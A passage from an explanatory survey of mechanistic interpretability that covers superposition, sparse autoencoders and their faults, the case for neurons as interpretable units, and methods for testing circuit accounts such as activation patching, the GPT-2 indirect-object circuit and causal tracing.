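A single active feature is recovered exactly, because its overlaps with the others are negative and ReLU removes them. Two active features each come out at half strength, and three all come out as zero. If the two coordinates of the plane were neurons, the first neuron would take the value 1 for one feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it would look polysemantic.

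The damage depends on how often features occur together, which is why sparsity matters. If each of the three features is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 0.12% of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time. A network with two dimensions could instead give two of the features a direction each and leave out the third. When features are rare, losing the third every time it occurs does more damage than occasional interference among all three.

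Most of the things people write about are rare in this sense. Few sentences are about the Golden Gate Bridge or contain Hebrew. A large network also has much more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlaps between features can therefore be far smaller than 0.5.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are overlapping directions, someone has to find those directions, and the neurons don't mark them. From 2023, the usual tool was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network with one hidden layer that is usually much wider than the layer under study. Arora and colleagues give the formula for its first half, the encoder, which turns a layer's activations h into a list of feature activations f:

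f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild h as a sum of learned directions, one for each feature:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre

In the classic version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of each learned direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by making the activations tiny and the directions long. In the example of the plane, an SAE with three hidden units could recover all three directions, provided the features mostly occur one at a time. Rotating the plane's two axes could not do this, because there would still be only two axes.

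In October 2023, Anthropic applied the method to the same one-layer model whose median neuron had scored 0. The SAE produced features for Hebrew text and for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Anthropic reported in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that different models had largely the same features.

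In 2024 the company scaled the method up to Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* summarises the result as millions of concepts, whose features were active across languages and in both text and images. The feature for the bridge was close to other features related to San Francisco. Readers could also browse 1,000 randomly selected features from each run, a fairer sample than a few hand-picked successes.

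### The faults of learned features

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and the missing part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing circuits requires SAEs at many layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

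Bushnaq thinks the usual way of reporting errors hides this. Increasing a model's loss (the measure of how badly it predicts) from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than increasing it from 4.5 to 5.0, because the better a model already is, the more computing power each further improvement takes. Nanda replied that researchers rarely know the exact relationship between loss and computing power for a given model, so converting one into the other is uncertain. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team still counted this error among the obstacles to reverse-engineering.

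Another fault is feature splitting, in which one feature divides into several narrower ones as the dictionary (the set of learned features) grows. Anthropic's 2023 summary describes the number of features as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model. An SAE with a small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while one with a larger dictionary might have a feature for each breed. Both descriptions can be useful, but a trained network has a fixed set of neurons, whereas its SAE features depend on the dictionary size a researcher chooses. This makes it hard to say that the SAE has found *the* parts of the network.

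The penalty on active features can also distort the features an SAE learns. Suppose two properties always occur together in the training text, and the network represents them with two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Learning a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 2λ, while learning one feature that points along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ. The SAE will therefore tend to merge them, even if later layers use each one separately. It might not merge them if it were trained on texts where the two properties often occur apart.

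A related distortion is absorption, in which a feature that seems to stand for words beginning with S may fail to activate on "snake" because a feature for snakes covers that case instead. Arora and colleagues list both splitting and absorption as reasons why learned features can themselves be polysemantic. They also note that a researcher following a model through its training would need a new or updated dictionary at every stage, whereas the neurons are there from the start.

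### The return to neurons

#### Circuits of the same size

Arora and colleagues' paper of January 2026 compares neurons directly with SAE features, in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model reads "The athlete that the managers like" and has to prefer "does" to "do". The researchers rank all the parts by an attribution score, keep those with the highest scores as the circuit, and set the rest to their average activations. They then measure the margin m, which is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The circuit C has a faithfulness of

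F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. If the whole model has a margin of 4, the fully ablated one has 0 and the circuit has 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. As a further check, they ablate only the circuit, which should bring the margin close to that of the fully ablated model.

Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. Earlier researchers had measured the layer's output, which mixes the neurons' activations together. Measuring the activations themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had also mostly used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect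 scores, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features.

Verb agreement is a narrow task, and the neurons on a short list might still be polysemantic. The result removes one advantage of SAEs but doesn't show whether people can interpret the neurons.

#### Networks without the old design flaws

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata describes retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judges that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer are easy to interpret.

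Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition more directly. If a network combines unrelated features in the same neurons when it has too few, the smaller versions should have more of these mixed neurons. Cammarata instead found neurons for broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

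*Zoom In* presented one circuit as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah assumed that later neurons would use this combination to reconstruct the car feature. Cammarata later reexamined the circuit and found that nothing in the network uses the combination, and he knows of no other published example. This is a serious problem for the original argument, but it concerns one circuit in one image classifier, and language models have far more concepts to store.

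Neurons in most recent language models are slightly more complicated than those in InceptionV1. Each one computes two quantities from the residual stream r and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · r) × (u · r)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate that is either nearly closed or open. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and they don't yet understand 2% to 4%.

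Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually adds uses that build on older ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call the combination arbitrary.

#### Descriptions that predict a neuron

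*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

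Tigges and colleagues next traced, across many passages of text, which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They sorted the results into modes, each a distinct way the rest of the network uses the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

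AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions. Given only a neuron's description, a language model was 95% accurate at telling passages in which the neuron fires from random text. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely about the same subject. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a wrong description.

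#### What a neuron writes and what makes it fire

A neuron affects the rest of the network in a very simple way. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out, it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream:

change in r = a(x) × w

The activation a(x) depends on the input x through every earlier layer, so it can be very complicated, while the vector w is the same for every input. In most earlier studies, researchers collected the inputs that make a(x) large and looked for something those inputs had in common. When they found nothing, they called the neuron polysemantic.

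*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to study what each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects seem unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name. A researcher who sorted the inputs by subject would conclude that the neuron has two jobs, while one who looked at its output would count only one.

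Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would pass this test, because it never adds both on the same token. The test also treats "John" as a single concept, though the apostle and the software share only a name, which may be all the network needs to predict the next word.

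They also answered two older objections to treating neurons as the parts of a network. The first was that the same direction might mean different things at different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret them, though there may be many.

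Someone who wants to know whether a model will behave badly needs to know which inputs make a neuron fire as well as what the neuron adds to the output. The test with written descriptions is more demanding in this respect because it requires predicting both when the neuron fires and how strongly.

### How to count a neuron's jobs

As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on judgment calls, mainly about how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron in the model responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. If only strong activations count, he estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Researchers also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. He regards the percentages as a rough guide and cares more about why two things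 share a neuron.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers designed a type of neuron called SoLU to discourage superposition. It made neurons easier to interpret but hurt the model's performance, which they fixed by adding a normalising step. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes their suspicion that this step had let superposition back in through the smaller activations. If ordinary language models do something similar, a study of only strong activations would miss the evidence.

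Tigges and colleagues can answer that they removed the weak activations and the loss rose by only 2.9%. But as Bushnaq pointed out about SAEs, a small rise in a strong model's loss can mean a considerable loss of ability. An average over ordinary text also reveals little about rare situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the neuron results tested on harder material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. On this view, an explanation should at least help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

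The measurements by inneratom-ai also qualify the 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. If these neurons are counted, the rule Tigges and colleagues used keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough for the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. Nobody has yet checked whether this is also true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

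*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. This could be another result of AlexNet's outdated design.

### Readable neurons and complex behaviour

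Even if every neuron had one clear job, a person might not be able to explain what the model does, because there would be too many neuron descriptions to read. According to inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, or about 286,000, at each token.

SAEs and transcoders give much shorter lists. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, perhaps a hundred learned features are active at a token. But these lists omit whatever the reconstruction gets wrong, so they describe the model only roughly, while the much longer lists of neurons describe it well. The neuron list can also be short for a single narrow question, as with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. Complex behaviour, such as deciding over many pages whether to follow an instruction, will rarely reduce to a difference in score between two words.

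Both approaches also usually assume that a direction has a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added to a language model's activations at four different strengths, though its direction stays the same. Hewitt also added together two vectors that each produced one behaviour, and the sum produced an unrelated third.

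This complicates the interpretation of SAEs, which describe activations as sums of features, and of neurons, which always write the same vector at varying strengths. One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, and the network may never use such vectors itself. Hewitt sees no reason to consider SAE directions more natural, and asks anyone who does to define "natural". The experiments show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength, but they don't measure how often this happens with the vectors that neurons write. Hewitt accepts that some directions may have stable meanings.

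### Interference between weights

Reverse-engineering also requires understanding the connections between parts, and interference weights are a problem for neurons as well as for learned features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions. If neuron i writes the vector wᵢ and a later neuron j reads along the direction gⱼ, the effective weight between them is gⱼ · wᵢ, which is rarely exactly zero even if the two neurons are unrelated.

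In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A method that splits a model's weights into simpler pieces also found fewer active pieces in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while the weights between them remain hard to read.

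In August 2026, Turner and colleagues studied the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, then multiplied out every path through the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, which gave each pair of tokens, features or outputs its own direct weight. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights.

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which requires predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model can still predict correctly because other paths outweigh its effect.

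Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is the change in the average loss when they remove it:

helpfulness = loss without the weight − loss with it

A harmful weight has a negative score. A weight's size did not reliably show whether it was helpful, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were sensible and helpful, but for one that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights linked it to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness worked better. "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN", and "E" moved up to second place.

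Removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for this loss), and removing 85% increased it by 0.1. This is good evidence that most virtual weights contribute little to the model's performance. But the helpful ones that remained still outnumbered the original transformer's parameters, so the description was longer than the model it described. Each virtual weight may be easier to understand than an original parameter, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of parts would need fewer weights.

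In a large model, even the scoring is not yet feasible. With 30 million features there are 9 × 10¹⁴ possible pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. They think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model across all inputs. Anthropic's team turned to attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time, largely to avoid these weights.

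### What would settle the matter

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different results when researchers retrain a network from a new random start. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated features together only because they are rarely active at the same time, so many pairings are about equally good. Cats might share a neuron with cars in one copy and with teapots in the next. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's uses develop from one another, so related combinations should recur across copies. Olah and colleagues saw a version of this contrast in their toy models, where the useful weights matched between two copies but the interference weights did not.

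A more direct test would be to search for circuits in which a later neuron recovers a concept from a combination of neurons that individually respond to other things. Superposition among neurons requires these circuits, and people once thought the car and the dogs were an example. If researchers found many such circuits in a modern language model, and confirmed by intervention that the later neurons depend on the combination, they would have a strong reason to prefer learned features. If a thorough search found almost none, they would lose the main reason for training a second network.

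Those results would explain why neurons look as they do, but not whether neurons or learned features describe a model better. To establish that, researchers would have to describe the same model in both ways, with the same number of parts and weights and without using the SAE's uncorrected error to fill the gaps, then compare how well each description predicts the model's behaviour on unfamiliar and difficult texts. SAEs would be an optional convenience if neurons predicted clearly better, but worth their errors and the computation they require if learned features did. If both descriptions needed hundreds of thousands of parts for each token, researchers would have to look for larger structures whichever parts they started from.

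## How to tell a true account of a network from a plausible one

A description of a network in terms of its neurons or learned features can be clear and fit every example researchers have looked at, but still be false. Researchers therefore have to run tests that could show the description is wrong, and many of the usual tests are easier to pass than they look.

### Patterns that mislead

Olah's imaginary dog-head probe succeeds in a layer that has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes. If each detector gives 1 when its part is present and 0 otherwise, the probe can learn to answer "dog head" whenever

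snout + fur + eyes > 2.5

A snout, fur and eyes rarely appear together without a dog's head, so the probe is nearly always right. An intervention may not reveal that the probe is reading three separate parts rather than a dog-head feature. If a researcher raises all three activations at once, the real dog-head detector in the next layer activates, just as it would if a dog-head feature had been switched on. A picture with the snout, fur and eyes in the wrong places is a better test. The probe will still classify it as a dog head, but a detector for whole heads should not activate.

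Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, met a similar problem in a real language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten that gave each neuron its highest values. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels showed people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear description of the neuron, but the three descriptions have nothing in common.

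Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether BERT's activations or chance had selected them, so that they wouldn't see patterns just because they expected to. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets selected by neurons and only 14% of those selected by chance, so the patterns were real. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets selected by random directions in BERT's activation space, which nobody would expect to mean anything. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences.

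BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. The datasets also occupy separate regions, so each has different sentences at the far end. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets. Their result is strong evidence against trusting top examples from a single dataset. It is weaker evidence against the units inside a layer that Cammarata and others have been counting, because the "neurons" Bolukbasi and colleagues studied were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence. The random directions were a useful control, much like the networks with random weights that Adebayo and colleagues used to test saliency maps.

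### What ablation and patching show

Top examples show what accompanies an activation. To learn what depends on it, researchers have to change it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
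3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
4. See how the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change.
5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

Suppose "Rome" normally beats "Paris" by 4 points on the first prompt and loses by 4 on the second. If patching one layer turns the 4-point lead into a 2-point deficit, the patch has shifted the result by 6 points, or 75% of the 8-point difference between the prompts.

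The second prompt determines what the experiment can reveal. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal where the model tracks the language. If a researcher swaps "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching reveals the parts of the model that distinguish the two people. It misses the parts that establish that the answer is a country, because those parts do the same thing in both runs.

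Ablation needs no second prompt, but the researcher has to choose a value to replace the component's output. If a component always outputs between 9 and 11, later layers may rely on getting roughly 10. Setting the output to 0 removes that 10 along with the variation that carries information, so the model may break for a reason unrelated to the task. Using the average output instead keeps the 10. But an average can also be unrealistic, as with a neuron that is always either −1 or 1 and never takes its average value of 0. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this kind of objection as a reason to use activations from real inputs.

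A more basic difficulty arises when parts can substitute for each other. Suppose a network outputs y = max(h₁, h₂), and the two units always have the same value, 3 on a normal input and 0 on a corrupted one. The table compares this network with one that computes the minimum.

| Experiment | y = max(h₁, h₂) | y = min(h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | 3 |
| Normal run, one unit set to 0 | 3 | 0 |
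| Normal run, both units set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, one unit restored to 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, both units restored to 3 | 3 | 3 |

A researcher who ablates one unit at a time will conclude that neither unit of the first network matters, though removing both destroys the output. Restoring one unit in a corrupted run shows that either is enough. In the second network, ablating one unit at a time shows that both matter, but a researcher who only restores one at a time will miss them. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two procedures noising and denoising, and stress the difference between them. Noising tests what the model needs to keep its behaviour, and denoising tests what is enough to bring the behaviour back.

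Restoring an activation can also overstate its importance. In one invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the effect of the information the head copied. A researcher might therefore wrongly leave the head out of the account.

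Testing units together avoids some of these errors, but the number of experiments grows quickly with the size of the group. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how the model completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

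#### Working back from the answer

A simple method for the task is to list the names, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps, starting at the output. They used path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to a chosen destination without changing its effects through other heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so there was no right answer.

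The researchers found three heads that raise the score of the right name, and called them name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

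Four other heads steer the name movers away from "John". They get their information from earlier heads that detect repeated names, and most of it concerns the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Giving the earlier heads false information about that position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

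To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. The lead fell by only 5%, because eight heads had taken over the copying, including several that had done little of it before. This is the max(h₁, h₂) problem in a real model. They suspected that the model had learned this redundancy because its training switched off parts at random. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually replace only part of what is lost, about 70% in one study, so ablating the original part often still has a visible effect.

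The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that make the right name less likely. It leaves out the neuron layers. The model can still do the task when any one of these layers except the first is removed, but it fails when all the later ones are removed together.

#### Three scores for a circuit

Let F(M) be the average lead of the right name in the whole model, and F(C) the lead when the researchers replace everything outside the circuit C with averages. Faithfulness requires the gap

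|F(M) − F(C)|

to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the lead.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit a backup. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with one copy looks perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked for completeness. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the circuit and the model should suffer equally from losing K, so

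|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example with two copies, let K be the copy in the circuit. The circuit now has nothing left and scores 0, while the model carries on with the other copy.

The circuit's 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when a program built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. Most of these sets mixed heads from different classes in ways nobody could explain. The circuit is therefore a good account of the intact model but a poor guide to how the model behaves when some sets of heads are knocked out.

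The last score measures minimality, which requires every part to matter in some situation. Each part did, although some changed the lead by only about 1% of its original size.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backups and the two opposing heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete account. Tests with random sets showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the program that searched for bad sets found about equally bad ones for both circuits.

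The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the circuit works by ruling out repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Inserting another mention of John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found this trick without the circuit, and that the four steering heads behaved in these sentences in a way their account did not cover.

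### What later work changed

Researchers have since questioned the scores more than the heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies of language models and found that no two tested their circuits in the same way. For example, some replaced whole components and others replaced single connections, and the studies differed in which values they substituted. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads, which left in place connections that the circuit excludes. Miller and colleagues found that small changes of this kind could considerably alter the scores of this circuit and others, so a score such as 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit.

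Some findings are sturdier because they hold up under several kinds of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the attention heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition, with 0% accuracy on the altered task and 100% on the normal one. The result was the same whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt. This agreement is good evidence that the heads matter, but weaker evidence of how they work.

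*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses the missing backups. It sorts connections into logic gates, including AND gates, which need all their inputs, and OR gates, which need only one. Search programs that only use noising cannot fully recover the OR gates, as with max(h₁, h₂). Which input they keep depends partly on chance, so 30 runs with different random starts gave noticeably different circuits. Adding denoising made the circuits more complete and more consistent across runs.

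A researcher can also remove a circuit and search again for a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, using circuits for telling whether a word refers to something living. The second search found almost nothing in any of the models. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections, because it favours compact circuits.

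The definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality allow odd results. Niels and Iván, in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, showed that removing parts can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. One reason is that a smaller circuit has fewer subsets to test. They also found that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal and still contain a smaller circuit with all three properties.

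The model's measured accuracy on the task also varies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the paper's own set of indirect-object prompts. The original figure of 99.3% required only that the model rank the right name above the wrong one, so stricter scoring could account for much of the difference. A circuit that explains why the model ranks one name above the other does not necessarily explain why it sometimes ranks a different word above both.

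### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive ideas that a fact should be edited where a model stores it and that a successful edit confirms the location. The test used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces it to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

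tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

Next they used ROME, which changes the weights of one layer, to replace each fact with a false one. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

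Part of the explanation may be that ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried less uniform editing methods and different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. That maximum came from an artificial task that used the same noisy input as the tracing.

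The researchers suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. On this view, a given fact happens to be stored in some layers but could have been stored in many others. Causal tracing may still be right about where the information is during a normal run, but a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored, since the edit might have worked almost anywhere. Similarly, a steering experiment can show that pushing on a direction changes a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction.

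### More than one right answer

So far, the danger has been a false account that passes the tests. Sometimes several accounts pass them and nothing in the tests favours one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

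where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

The part v₁ alone gives the right output for every input. So do v₂ and v₄ together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, although neither is enough by itself. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they support different accounts of the network. In one it copies x₂, and in the other it mixes the inputs and then removes x₁. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is also faithful. Removing any one of its parts breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough alone. A researcher who tests parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three are necessary.

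To test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, researchers often swap an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching swap in the network, and check whether the outputs change in the same way. Even in a very small trained network, several different algorithms can pass this test perfectly, and a single algorithm can match several different parts of the network equally well.

How much it matters which account is true depends on what the account is for. Any account that passes the tests is good enough for predicting or controlling a network within the range of those tests. Outside that range, two accounts that agree on every tested input may predict different outputs, so researchers need to find a measurement for which the accounts predict different results. The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answer to every sum, but Zhong and colleagues could compare them because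 the two algorithms predict different scores on other measurements. If no possible measurement could distinguish two accounts, it is doubtful that there is a fact about which one is true.

### Why the search is hard

A network of only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better method could avoid most of these tests. They studied networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, which transformers also contain.

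Many of these questions probably have no efficient method of solution. They are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. In the table, a circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are set to zero.

| What a researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size, for one input | NP-complete |
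| The same for every possible input | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete for one input |
| A small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit for one input, with at least one neuron it cannot lose | Efficient method exists |
| Neurons that fire for one list of inputs and stay quiet for another | Efficient method exists |
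| Whether the network can lose any part of a given set of neurons | Manageable if the set is small |

The jump between the first two rows comes from checking. For one input, anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once. For every input, the claim has the form

there is a circuit C such that, for all x, C(x) = M(x)

and even checking one candidate may require an enormous search for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail elsewhere.

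The problem remains hard even if the network is shallower or a circuit close to the smallest would do. It is easier to find a circuit that meets a weaker requirement, such as the kind in the fifth row. A program can put the neurons in some order and ablate them from the front. The output is right with none ablated and wrong with all of them ablated, so at some point ablating one more neuron makes it wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, the program can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. That neuron and all those after it form a sufficient circuit. The circuit fails without that first neuron, but many of the others may be unnecessary.

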